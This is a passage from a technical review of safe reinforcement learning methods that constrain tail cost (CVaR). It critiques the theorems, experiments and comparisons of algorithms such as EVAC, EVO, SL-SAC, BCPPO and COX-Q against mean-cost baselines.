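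Running an extra batch for every parameter is impractical for a neural network. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) avoids this by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the CVaR formula through the simulated costs, which gives every component of the gradient at once. In its hedging test, the resulting policies behaved much like policies trained on plain CVaR in normal conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios, at every training sample size. The method needs a simulator whose costs are differentiable in the policy's parameters, which rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot touches a hazard.

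### A fitted tail inside the critic

NS and colleagues built the fit into a distributional critic in their algorithm EVAC (Extreme Valued Actor-Critic). EVAC handles rare penalties in the reward and has no separate cost or constraint. It reverses the sign of the reward so that bad outcomes lie in the upper tail, as they do for costs. It uses ordinary quantile regression up to the 0.96-quantile, and above that two networks predict the tail's shape and scale for each state and action. EVAC draws 96% of its training targets from the quantile-regression part and the rest from the fitted tail, and the actor minimises CVaR at α = 0.05.

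EVAC fits excesses taken from the critic's predictions above the 0.96-quantile, not from observed outcomes. The fit can smooth noise in these predictions, but it can't restore an event missing from them. If a critic predicted zero at every quantile level for policy B, which has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes, every excess would also be zero.

NS and colleagues compared EVAC with three agents that have similar quantile critics but no fitted tail. In the locomotion tasks, the agent incurred a penalty of 30 or 50 with probability 0.05 at each step where its speed or angle exceeded a limit. The navigation tasks penalised time inside hazards, with probability 0.05 for one large hazard and 0.03 for several small ones. The table gives averages over five trained agents.

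| Task | Time in risky region: EVAC | Quantile agents | Return: EVAC | Quantile agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 638–1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 272–374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 190–588 |
| One large hazard | 0% | 11–18% | 5.7 | 4.2–5.6 |
| Several small hazards | 2.6% | 13–22% | 5.6 | 4.9–5.5 |

EVAC avoided the risky regions far better on every task, though its return was somewhat lower on Hopper and Walker2d. Training lasted only 100,000 steps for locomotion and 70,000 for navigation, so data were scarce. But the penalties were rare only per step. An agent that spends 100 steps above the speed limit has a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty, which is a very different problem from an accident that happens in one episode out of 100.

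They also compared each critic's predictions with real returns from a fixed starting state. EVAC's average gap was 14.9 on HalfCheetah, 0.6 on Hopper and 3.3 on Walker2d, while the smallest gaps among the other agents were 37.6, 28.8 and 22.0. But each critic predicted the returns of its own policy, and a policy that stays out of the risky region has returns that vary less and are easier to predict. Some of EVAC's advantage may therefore come from its policy rather than its tail model.

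Lowering the threshold from the 0.96-quantile to the 0.90-quantile on HalfCheetah raised the time above the speed limit from 2.9% to 35%, which NS and colleagues attribute to a poorer fit. But the reported CVaR of the return improved from 157 to 184, so which threshold was better depends on the safety measure used.

EX-DRL, the hedging method of Malekzadeh and colleagues, fits a distribution to the worst 5% of the critic's quantiles and draws artificial tail samples from it. With 100 quantiles, the fit would use only five numbers. The method also restricts the shape parameter to between 0 and 1, which suits heavy-tailed markets and keeps CVaR finite.

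The printed loss averages the errors on tail samples and ordinary samples separately and then adds the two averages, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes as much weight as the other 95%. The prediction for the worst 5% point would then settle near the worst 0.5% point. Averaging the errors over all samples together avoids this problem.

In the experiment, a trader hedges a changing portfolio of options every day for 30 days. Malekzadeh and colleagues ran 5,000 test scenarios with and without the fitted tail. At a volatility of 0.5, when the agents minimised CVaR at α = 0.01, the fitted tail reduced the loss at the 99% level from 14.6 to 13.0, while the mean loss was almost the same (5.35 with it and 5.25 without). When they minimised VaR at α = 0.05, the loss at the 95% level fell by less, from 9.9 to 9.5. The plain quantile agent did slightly better at volatilities of 0.1 and 0.4. Malekzadeh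 and colleagues attribute this to the fixed 5% tail and expect that tuning it for each volatility would reverse those results.

### EVO: a constraint on an extreme quantile

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the method to constrained learning. Their algorithm, EVO, sets the threshold at the policy's mean cost $J_C$ and fits the costs above it by maximum likelihood. The constraint is

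$$J_C + q_H \le d, \qquad q_H = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{p_u}{p_u-\nu}\Big)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

This is the extreme-quantile formula with u = J_C and α = p_u − ν, so EVO constrains a VaR. The number ν sets how far into the tail the constraint reaches. EVO updates the policy with CPO's trust-region step, and only the mean term in the printed update depends on the candidate policy. The tail term therefore works as a safety margin subtracted from the budget.

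EVO raises ν when the mean cost is above the budget and lowers it when the mean is below, which Gao and colleagues say encourages exploration. At ν = 0, the margin is zero and only the constraint on the mean remains. Policy A, which costs 100 in 10% of episodes, has a mean cost of 10. With a budget of 25, the rule would lower ν to zero even though the worst tenth of episodes still cost 100 each.

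EVO also uses two tail fits to prioritize replay, one for high costs and one for high reward advantages. It replays each sample in proportion to the sum of its quantile levels in the two fits. The replay formula does not correct for the resulting oversampling.

To get more excesses, EVO reuses samples from earlier policies and multiplies each old cost by the ratio π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), where π₀ is the policy that collected the sample. This preserves the mean but distorts the tail. Suppose one action always costs 10 and all others cost 0, and the old policy takes the costly action half the time but the new policy takes it a quarter of the time. Half the old samples then have a rescaled cost of 5, while the new policy incurs a cost of 10 a quarter of the time. Both have a mean of 2.5, but the rescaled data contain no cost above 5. Using the ratio to weight each sample in the fit, and leaving its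 cost unchanged, would avoid the distortion.

### What EVO proves

The first theorem bounds the mean cost after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - q_H + \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k)\big]$$

$D_{TV}$ measures how much the action probabilities change, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. CPO has the same bound without $q_H$. If the margin is at least as large as the last term, the new policy's mean cost is certain to be within the budget. This is the paper's "zero-violation" guarantee, which doesn't cover individual episodes.

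The required margin can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and the trust-region size in the experiments, the last term can reach about 1,400ε. Since the margin has to fit inside the budget, a budget of 25 guarantees safety in this worst case only if ε is below 0.018. EVO also can't calculate the required ν in advance, because ν depends on the next policy.

The second theorem states that EVO is less likely to exceed the budget than a method that constrains the mean. The proof derives an upper bound on this probability for each method and shows that EVO's bound is smaller by ν. But a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller probability, since each method's actual probability could be anywhere below its bound.

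The third theorem concerns variance, and NS and colleagues make the same argument for EVAC. It compares two estimates of an extreme quantile, one from all the costs and one from only the excesses, with the threshold taken as known. The variance of the second is ν/(1 − p_u + ν) times that of the first. If a fifth of episodes lie above the threshold and the target is the 0.99-quantile, this ratio is 19%. But the calculation assumes as many excesses as episodes. With only a fifth as many, the ratio is 96%, and the remaining reduction comes from ignoring the error in the threshold. The theorem doesn't measure the real advantage of a fitted curve, which is that every excess helps to determine its two parameters.

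### EVO's experiments

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost budget of 25, ten million training steps and six seeds. In the navigation tasks, EVO's average cost quickly fell below the budget and stayed there. CPO exceeded the budget on PointGoal1, and WCSAC exceeded it on CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah.

They also scored each method by dividing its average return during training by its share of violating episodes plus a small constant. After normalisation, EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks. It led clearly on PointGoal1 (0.275 against 0.192 for the next method) but only slightly on HalfCheetah (0.233 against 0.231). Sauté, which adds the remaining budget to the state, was marginally ahead on Swimmer. The score combines return and violations, and the learning curves show averages, so neither measures the CVaR of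 the trained policies.

In ablation tests, a constant quantile constraint kept costs down but reduced reward. Performance fell without prioritised replay, and the fitted tail varied more without old samples. Fitting the tail took less than ten seconds of a twelve-hour training run.

### Where the assumptions fail

The mean is a low threshold for a theorem about the far tail. Suppose costs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 in 90% of episodes and a mean of 50 in the other 10%, so the overall mean is 9.5. The table shows the CVaR from a moment fit at two thresholds, given unlimited data.

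| Threshold | Episodes above it | CVaR at α = 0.01 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 (the mean) | 21.7% | 150 | 361 |
| 40 | 4.5% | 165 | 281 |
| True value | | 165 | 280 |

With the threshold at the mean, the fit mixes the two kinds of episode and overestimates one value while underestimating the other. The higher threshold isolates the dangerous kind but leaves only 45 excesses from 1,000 episodes, compared with 217 at the mean. Troop and colleagues developed a bias correction that allows lower thresholds, but only for continuous, heavy-tailed costs.

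Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones, because the threshold has to be high. They suggest first stretching the differences with a nonlinear transformation. If the transformation is increasing, inverting it recovers VaR exactly, but not CVaR, because the average of the transformed costs is not the transformed average. They report that the generalized Pareto distribution fitted their training data better than a normal distribution did, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it is a poor measure of fit in the far tail, where both are close to 1.

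A more basic problem is that benchmark episode costs are whole numbers with a maximum, often 1,000. With enough episodes, the highest cost will almost surely equal the highest value the policy can produce, so the maxima settle on a single value and the theorem's condition fails. A smooth curve may still be a good approximation when costs spread over hundreds of values, but it fails for policy A, whose excesses over the mean are all exactly 90. The moment formula then divides by zero, and the likelihood has no maximum. EX-DRL also requires a shape parameter of zero or more, which gives some probability to costs above any maximum.

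Even when the curve is appropriate, its shape is hard to estimate from a few excesses. The standard error of the maximum-likelihood shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.17 for the 50 excesses in the earlier example. With the mean excess held at 10, lowering the shape from 0.2 to 0 reduces CVaR at α = 0.001 from 89 to 69, while raising it to 0.4 increases CVaR to 125. Davar and colleagues found moment fits more stable than maximum likelihood in their hedging problem. Gao and colleagues report that EVO met its constraint with as few as 10 samples on PointCircle1 and with more than 20 on PointGoal1. A rough safety margin can also keep a policy within its budget, so this result doesn't show that 20 samples give an accurate tail.

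The theorem also assumes independent draws from one distribution, but every policy update changes the distribution. EVO's old samples come from several policies, and the rescaling doesn't recover the current tail. POTPG meets the assumption by running new episodes for every fit. If episodes last 1,000 steps, one CVaR estimate from its smaller batch of 1,000 episodes would take a million steps, a tenth of EVO's training run.

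## Comparisons with methods that constrain the mean

EVO subtracts its fitted tail from the budget, so it is in effect a mean-cost method with a reduced cost limit. A designer could instead reduce the limit by hand, without a distributional critic. A tail constraint is worth the added complexity only if it keeps the worst episodes within the original budget while losing less reward than a hand-picked limit.

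### What a lower mean limit guarantees

Let b be the average cost of the better 1 − α of episodes. The mean then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

Cost is never negative, so b is at least 0, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

By the earlier bound, limiting the mean cost to αd keeps CVaR within d. For d = 25 and α = 0.1, that limit is 2.5. Keswani and colleagues prove the same inequality and show that the worst case has zero cost in a fraction 1 − α of episodes and the same high cost in all the rest.

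The first equation also shows what a tail constraint permits. CVaR is within d exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \alpha d + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

For a given mean cost, higher costs in ordinary episodes leave less for the tail. A CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 therefore allows a mean of 2.5 if the better 90% of episodes cost nothing, 11.5 if they average 10, and 25 if every episode costs 25. It is equivalent to a mean limit of 2.5 only when all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes. That was nearly true of WCSAC in its 2021 test, where the strictest agent's final mean cost was about what a tightened mean limit would have required.

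### When a tail constraint can earn more reward

Suppose a robot has to cross a hazard to reach its goal, and the crossing always incurs a cost of 10. The CVaR of the cost is then 10 at every α, well within a budget of 25, but no policy that always reaches the goal can meet a mean limit of 2.5. The designer could notice this and raise the mean limit to 10.

Adjusting the limit doesn't always help. In this invented task, a policy chooses one of three routes at the start of each episode, possibly at random:

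| Route | Reward | Cost | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 | 20 in every episode | 20 | 20 |
| Gamble | 10 | 100 in 10% of episodes | 10 | 100 |
| Detour | 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 25, the tail constraint allows the steady route and its reward of 9. Under a mean constraint, the agent never chooses that route at any limit, because the gamble has a higher reward and a lower mean cost. It mixes the gamble with the detour instead. The mixture keeps CVaR within 25 only if the agent gambles in at most a quarter of episodes, which limits the reward to 6.25. The best mean limit in this example is 2.5, and its reward is almost a third lower than the steady route's.

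The advantage depends on the agent being able to choose between steady costs and rare large ones. If the agent can shorten the tail only by lowering the mean, a mean constraint set at the right level leads to the same policy.

### When a mean limit is safer

Averaging the mean costs of separate layouts gives the mean cost over all episodes, but averaging their CVaRs can give a value lower than the CVaR over all episodes. A tightened limit on the mean therefore protects against high tail costs across all episodes without the error that averaging CVaRs introduces into WCSAC's multiplier.

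A mean critic also represents some rare costs better. A critic with 32 fixed quantiles can miss policy B's costs entirely, but a mean critic can represent their mean of 10, which is four times the tightened limit, with a single number. It still needs examples of the bad episodes in its training data.

Low limits require accurate estimates. Keswani and colleagues prove that a CVaR constraint gives a stronger guarantee than a mean constraint, but they use the same numerical budget for both. The table also includes the tightened mean limit, derived by the same argument. Here δ is the root mean square error of the learned quantiles, in the same units as the budget.

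| Constraint on the critic's estimate | Guaranteed limit on true CVaR | With d = 25 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most d | (d + δ)/α | 250 + 10δ |
| Mean at most αd | d + δ/α | 25 + 10δ |
| CVaR at most d | d + δ/√α | 25 + 3.2δ |

Tightening the limit removes most of the difference. The remaining difference is a greater sensitivity to critic error, which matters because the converted budget shrinks from about 2.5 to 0.25. An error of 0.25 in the predicted mean would be as large as the whole limit. But a critic trained only to predict the mean may have a smaller error than δ, so the last two rows don't show which method is more reliable.

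Keswani and colleagues also prove that using the CVaR of recent episode costs increases the multiplier at least as much as using their mean. Lowering the mean budget also makes the multiplier increase more.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would train the mean-cost method at several budgets between αd and d, measure the episode-cost CVaR of every agent, and compare returns at equal CVaR. Comparing CVaR at equal mean cost would show whether the tail constraint changes the shape of the cost distribution. Both methods should use the same critic, exploration scheme and multiplier rule, since each can change the cost by itself. The simplest control is the same algorithm at α = 1 with a lower budget. Kim and colleagues ran SDAC at α = 1 and α = 0.25, but left the budget unchanged.

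Measuring the tail also takes many episodes. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 2.5% of episodes and nothing otherwise, so its mean cost is 2.5 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25. With 100 test episodes, the measured CVaR has a standard error of about 16. Reducing that to 4 takes about 1,500 episodes. Results should be available for each training run, because one bad run can produce most of the tail when runs are pooled.

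### SL-SAC: lower average cost, unmeasured tails

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC at α = 0.5 on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 25, five training seeds and 30 test episodes. They compared it with quantile WCSAC and four mean-cost methods, which combined either SAC or TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, with either a standard or a PID multiplier. A PID multiplier responds to the current excess over the budget, its running total and its rate of change.

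SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including a tie with WCSAC on HalfCheetah. The table compares SL-SAC with the mean-cost method with the highest return among those within the budget. Choosing the best of four methods after seeing the results favours the mean-cost methods.

| Task | SL-SAC return | SL-SAC mean cost | Best mean-cost method | Its return | Its mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
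| Ant | 3,104 | 3.6 | SAC-PID | 1,823 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,828 | 0.0 | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,777 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 3,004 | 5.1 | TD3-Lagrangian | 2,873 | 23.6 |
| Hopper | 1,293 | 12.5 | SAC-Lagrangian | 935 | 18.6 |
| Swimmer | 13.1 | 2.4 | TD3-Lagrangian | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,184 | 0.0 | SAC-PID | 5,428 | 0.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.7 | 8.9 | SAC-PID | 28.4 | 11.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 22.2 | 10.1 | SAC-PID | 23.9 | 21.5 |
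| PointCircle1 | 46.7 | 19.2 | TD3-Lagrangian | 69.6 | 4.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 11.0 | 16.9 | TD3-PID | 16.4 | 17.4 |

SL-SAC had the higher return on four velocity tasks, and a mean-cost method had the higher return on the other six. On PointCircle1, TD3-Lagrangian earned 49% more reward than SL-SAC at about a fifth of the cost.

The study reports only mean costs, but the inequality gives an upper bound on CVaR. At α = 0.5, CVaR is at most twice the mean, so a mean of 12.5 or less guarantees a CVaR within the budget of 25. SL-SAC meets this condition on seven tasks and SAC-PID on five. At α = 0.1, the guarantee requires a mean of 2.5 or less, which SL-SAC achieved only on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid. Its CVaR on the other tasks may also be within the budget, but the mean costs are not enough to establish this.

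The reported spreads suggest that some runs had much higher costs than the means indicate. Keswani and colleagues describe the spreads as standard errors across seeds, but the one for SL-SAC on Hopper is 23.4 around a mean of 12.5. The standard error of nonnegative averages can't exceed their mean, so the label must be wrong there. On CarCircle1, the mean is 8.87 and the spread is 12.54, a ratio of √2. Three runs would give exactly this ratio if one had all the cost and the other two had none. The costly run would then have averaged 26.6, just over the budget. This is a guess, and it conflicts with the stated five seeds, but WCSAC's figures have the same ratio on both circle tasks.

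One ablation comes close to isolating the tail constraint. Keswani and colleagues varied α from 1 to 0.2 with the same critics and optimiser. Lower values reduced the average training cost, while the agent with α = 1 often had costs near or above the limit. Returns stayed competitive at all values. But α affects both the actor's penalty and the multiplier, and the ablation doesn't separate those two effects. It also didn't test α = 1 with a lower budget, which might have reduced cost just as well.

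Some of SL-SAC's advantage comes from how it trains its reward critics rather than from how it estimates costs. It adds random noise to the updates of its six reward critics to keep them from converging to poor solutions. Replacing these noisy updates with a standard optimiser lowered the return and made costs more variable.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads, SL-SAC and WCSAC clearly outperformed the mean-cost methods, but no method met the limit of 0.1 violations per episode on average. This is one of the better results for quantile critics, though it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the critic or the tail constraint.

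### BCPPO: the worst of 20 episodes

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) measured tail cost as well as mean cost in *BCPPO*. They trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 175 runs of about one million steps. Their own method, BCPPO, constrains mean cost and penalises actions on which five separately trained mean-cost critics disagree. The penalty uses a formula from option pricing but simplifies to a constant times the standard deviation of the critics' predictions.

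QR PPO adds the upper tail of a 32-quantile critic to the cost signal. The other methods were CPPO (which gives extra weight to high-cost rollouts), a reimplementation of Gaussian WCSAC, and three standard methods that constrain mean cost: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS.

All the agents faced an artificial cost, made up of a small penalty for large actions and a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the observation vector became too large. Costs are per-step averages, with a limit of 0.65 for the navigation tasks and 3.4 for Ant. Hou and colleagues report CVaR at α = 0.05 from 20 test episodes per run, so the tail is the single worst episode. The table averages results over the five runs.

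| Agent | Goal1: return | Mean, worst cost | Push1: return | Mean, worst cost | Ant: return | Mean, worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.10, 0.20 | 1,287 | 0.12, 0.16 |
| QR PPO | 10.0 | 0.16, 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.14, 0.28 | 797 | 0.05, 0.12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 1.46, 2.01 | 0.41 | 0.44, 1.33 | 3,943 | 0.48, 0.54 |
| CPO | 25.1 | 1.12, 1.70 | 0.31 | 0.69, 1.46 | 4,574 | 0.65, 0.75 |
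| WCSAC | 0.0 | 0.01, 0.01 | −2.3 | 0.61, 1.08 | −195 | 3.91, 4.44 |

Of the 175 final policies, 18 had a mean cost within the limit but a worst episode above it. Checking the mean alone would therefore have missed a bad tail, but only in about a tenth of the policies.

QR PPO's worst episode on Goal1 had a much lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian's, but PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was also nine times as high and more than twice the limit. QR PPO's worst episode was 2.2 times its mean cost on Goal1, compared with 1.4 times for PPO-Lagrangian. On Push1, the ratios were 2.0 for QR PPO and 3.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. These results don't show that the quantile critic consistently shortened the tail beyond lowering overall cost.

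The same ratios suggest that the most cautious mean limit is stricter than necessary. At α = 0.05, the guarantee would require a mean of 0.0325 on the navigation tasks. The worst episode's cost was three times the mean, so a limit of about 0.2 would probably have been enough for the observed episodes. A mean-cost agent at that intermediate limit would be a serious competitor to QR PPO, but Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't retune the controllers or test other budgets.

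BCPPO had a higher return than QR PPO on four of the five tasks and a lower worst-episode cost on three. This is some evidence for controlling the mean with several critics, but the results varied widely between seeds. Bootstrap confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three comparisons, two with WCSAC and one with FOCOPS.

The comparison on Ant provides little information about constraints, because BCPPO's multiplier was above zero in just 0.1% of logged updates. When the multiplier is zero, the disagreement penalty also disappears, so BCPPO was almost always running as ordinary PPO. Its return was still only a third of PPO-Lagrangian's, probably in large part because the two came from different codebases with different training settings. WCSAC's poor results may also be specific to the reimplementation and the artificial cost, and Hou and colleagues caution against generalising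 from them.

The ablations cover parts of BCPPO. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects. Changing the multiplier rule mattered more on Button1, where letting the controller keep accumulating error while the multiplier was at its limit raised the worst-episode cost from 0.41 to 0.67. The study didn't test a version of QR PPO that used the average of all its quantiles, so it doesn't separate the effect of the quantile critic from that of the tail signal.

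Disagreement among mean-cost critics also cannot replace a tail estimate. It was higher in regions that Hou and colleagues had removed from the training data, but its correlation with the critics' prediction errors was close to zero.

### Separating the critic from the constraint

COX-Q, Li and colleagues' algorithm with five pooled quantile critics, combines a new way of learning costs with a new exploration rule. The rule steers the agent towards actions that might improve both reward and cost, and takes smaller exploratory steps when predicted cost nears the limit. Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with mean-cost and tail-aware methods on four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks, using ten seeds per method, and reported mean costs. The cost limit is 10 for the navigation tasks, but for the velocity tasks the paper gives it as 5 in one place and 25 in another.

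The ablation separates the effect of the critics from that of the exploration rule. Every version with the pooled critics had higher returns than the baselines, even without the new exploration. The exploration rule mainly kept the cost incurred during data collection within the budget in the velocity tasks, and it made little difference in navigation. Every version used about the top half of the quantiles wherever it estimated CVaR, so the ablation doesn't show what the tail constraint contributed.

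They also tested driving policies in 2,000 episodes per scenario, enough to count fairly rare accidents. The table shows how many episodes ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a serious rule violation. CAL is a mean-cost method that deliberately makes high cost estimates.

| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 196 | 193 | 103 |
| Intersection | 53 | 24 | 14 |
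| T-junction | 81 | 36 | 21 |

COX-Q had roughly half the accident rate of CAL, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. Each method had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference between them.

A tail constraint could hardly have caused the improvement. Each accident costs 10 and ends the episode, so if accidents happen with probability p, the mean cost is 10p, ignoring the separate cost of leaving the planned route. When p is below α, CVaR is 10p/α, which is the mean divided by α, so limiting one is equivalent to limiting the other. The improvement must have come from better cost estimates, different exploration or chance.

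Miranda and Bernardino, in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, used a quantile critic to constrain the mean cost rather than the tail. Their algorithm, DS-SLAC, learns from a robot's camera images and infers the parts of the state that the camera doesn't show. The actor's penalty averages all the quantiles, and the multiplier uses the mean cost of the current policy. DS-SLAC learned a safe policy on three of four Safety Gym tasks. In the abstract, Miranda and Bernardino describe its results on two tasks as better than those of leading algorithms, but in the introduction they call them comparable.

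Any improvement there came without a constraint on the tail of the cost distribution. This fits the earlier PointGoal results for WCSAC, where replacing the Gaussian critic with a quantile critic reduced mean cost far more than lowering α did.

Miranda and Bernardino wanted to constrain CVaR, but updating the multiplier from the replay buffer made training unstable. They concluded that using fresh data ruled out a CVaR-based multiplier. SL-SAC avoids this limitation by calculating CVaR from the costs of recent episodes.

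### Remembering past cost

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) presents Safe SAC, an algorithm that adds the cost incurred so far to the state and subtracts a penalty from the reward once that cost exceeds the limit. It also restricts the agent to actions for which past cost plus predicted future cost stays within the limit. The prediction is a mean, so Safe SAC needs no distributional critic.

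The penalty weight starts high and falls by 5% after each batch in which no episode exceeds the limit. A single episode over the limit prevents this decrease, which makes the algorithm somewhat sensitive to the tail.

Jiang and colleagues prove that one version of the penalty solves a problem with a limit on the expected excess, E[(C − d)₊]. They call this a CVaR constraint, but it is a different quantity. Setting ν = d in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows how the two are related:

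$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-d)_+\big]$$

For policy A and a budget of 25, an expected excess of only 7.5 gives a bound of 100 at α = 0.1, which equals the true CVaR. The designer also can't set the limit on the excess directly, because that limit depends on the penalty weight in a way that is unknown before training.

Jiang and colleagues compared Safe SAC with WCSAC on StaticEnv, with a cost limit of 8, and on two highway tasks and a navigation task with a puddle. Average costs over five runs were similar, and Safe SAC had higher returns in most tasks. They credit the higher returns to double reward critics and an entropy bonus, but WCSAC also has both.

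The comparison of Safe SAC with WCSAC sets α = 0.9, which makes WCSAC almost risk-neutral, so it mostly compares two ways of controlling the mean. The results include no tail costs and no runs at matched mean cost. In the ablations, Safe SAC needed both the memory of past cost and the reward penalty in a grid world, while on the highway the agent was safe but too cautious with memory alone. The ablations don't test WCSAC's critic or tail constraint.

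### Several agents with a shared tail

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends WCSAC to teams of agents. Its algorithm, WCMASAC, uses CVaR as a joint measure of safety and updates the agents one after another. Liu and colleagues report higher reward and fewer constraint violations than earlier methods on tasks based on Safety-Gymnasium. Fewer violations don't necessarily mean a lower CVaR. WCMASAC also changes the exploration and the order of updates, so the results don't isolate the effect of the tail constraint.

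For a team of agents, a tail constraint on the joint cost can reward avoiding simultaneous failures, which no limit on the mean cost can do. Suppose each of two agents incurs a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes. If they never fail in the same episode, their joint cost is 100 in 10% of episodes. If they always fail together, it is 200 in 5% of episodes. The mean joint cost is 10 in both cases, but the joint CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100 in the first and 200 in the second. The advantage depends on the choice of α. At α = 0.1, each agent has a CVaR of 50, and the joint CVaR is 100 in both cases.

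## When the tail can be controlled without giving up the task

A tail constraint can fail for three reasons. There may be no policy that is both safe and rewarding. There may be one that training never reaches. Or the critic may estimate costs incorrectly, so the actor avoids a good policy or settles on a dangerous one. These failures look much alike in experiments, but the first calls for a larger cost budget, the second for better exploration, and the third for better cost estimates.

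### Whether a safe and rewarding policy exists

Control theory has an exact test for a hard limit, where no violation is acceptable. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, define the smallest worst-case violation that any policy can achieve from a state s, assuming deterministic dynamics:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t \; h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

Here h is positive when a state violates the limit. If V*_h(s) is above zero, every policy that starts from s eventually violates the limit, and the agent can only make the violation smaller. With a tail budget, the corresponding question is how much reward is left among the policies that satisfy it:

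$$R^*(d) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$$

If R*(d) is no better than the return from doing nothing, no algorithm can control the tail and perform the task.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that the robot starts each Safety-Gymnasium navigation episode clear of obstacles, so it can avoid all cost by staying where it is. At least one policy therefore always meets the tail budget, though it may earn little reward.

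SafeDreamer is also the best evidence that the reward can be high while the cost is low. It trains a network, called a world model, to predict future observations, rewards and costs, and uses the predictions to plan or to train its policy. It reached a mean cost near zero on five camera-based tasks, including PointGoal2 and PointButton1. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1 it also matched the reward of DreamerV3, a similar agent with no cost constraint.

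SafeDreamer constrains the mean cost, but its limit on these tasks is 2.0 instead of the usual 25. A mean of at most 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1, and this limit is below that. Huang and colleagues tested each policy for only ten episodes, so they could easily have missed a rare accident. The robot also had front and rear camera views, so the result may not hold for agents with the standard lidar readings.

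*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports similar evidence from a Safety-Gymnasium Goal task. A soft actor-critic (SAC) agent with a filter that used rollouts to check for danger had no violations, and its return was at least as high as that of CPO and ordinary SAC.

### Safe behaviour that training never reaches

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a maze to show how a cautious agent can miss a good policy. Reaching the goal earns 16 points. A short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes 32 points on average. A longer route avoids the zone.

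Greenberg and colleagues' example agent maximises the CVaR of reward, so it learns only from the worst episodes in each batch. At α = 0.05, these are usually episodes in which it paid the guard or never reached the goal. Successful trips along the long route are never among them, so the agent learns nothing from those trips. They call this "blindness to success". At one point in training, 90% of episodes ended with the same low return, so a small change to the policy did not affect the worst 5% and the gradient was zero. They prove that with 400 episodes per batch and a quarter of outcomes tied for worst, the chance of escaping this plateau within a million updates is below one in ten million.

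They address this by starting training at α = 1 and gradually lowering α, while sampling dangerous conditions more often. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* reports that the standard method also fails in a similar maze at α = 0.1, but that adding the gradient of a quantile lets the agent find the safe route.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues turned the payment into a cost in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, GuardedMaze, uses a budget of 5 and an α of 0.05.

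| Route | Cost | Mean cost, 10% chance of a guard | Mean cost, 15% chance of a guard | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2, or 20 with a guard | 3.8 | 4.7 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the guard is present in 10% of episodes, the short route has a higher reward and a lower mean cost than the long one. No limit on the mean cost can then make the long route the better choice, so this task requires a tail constraint.

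WCSAC has a distributional cost critic, but it found the long route in only six of ten training runs with a 15% chance of a guard, and in three of ten with a 10% chance. In the other runs it never reached the goal by either route. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean cost, took the short route every time.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimates of the long route's cost, although they report no measurements of those estimates. If they are right, the high estimates keep the agent away from the route, so the critic gets no data to correct them.

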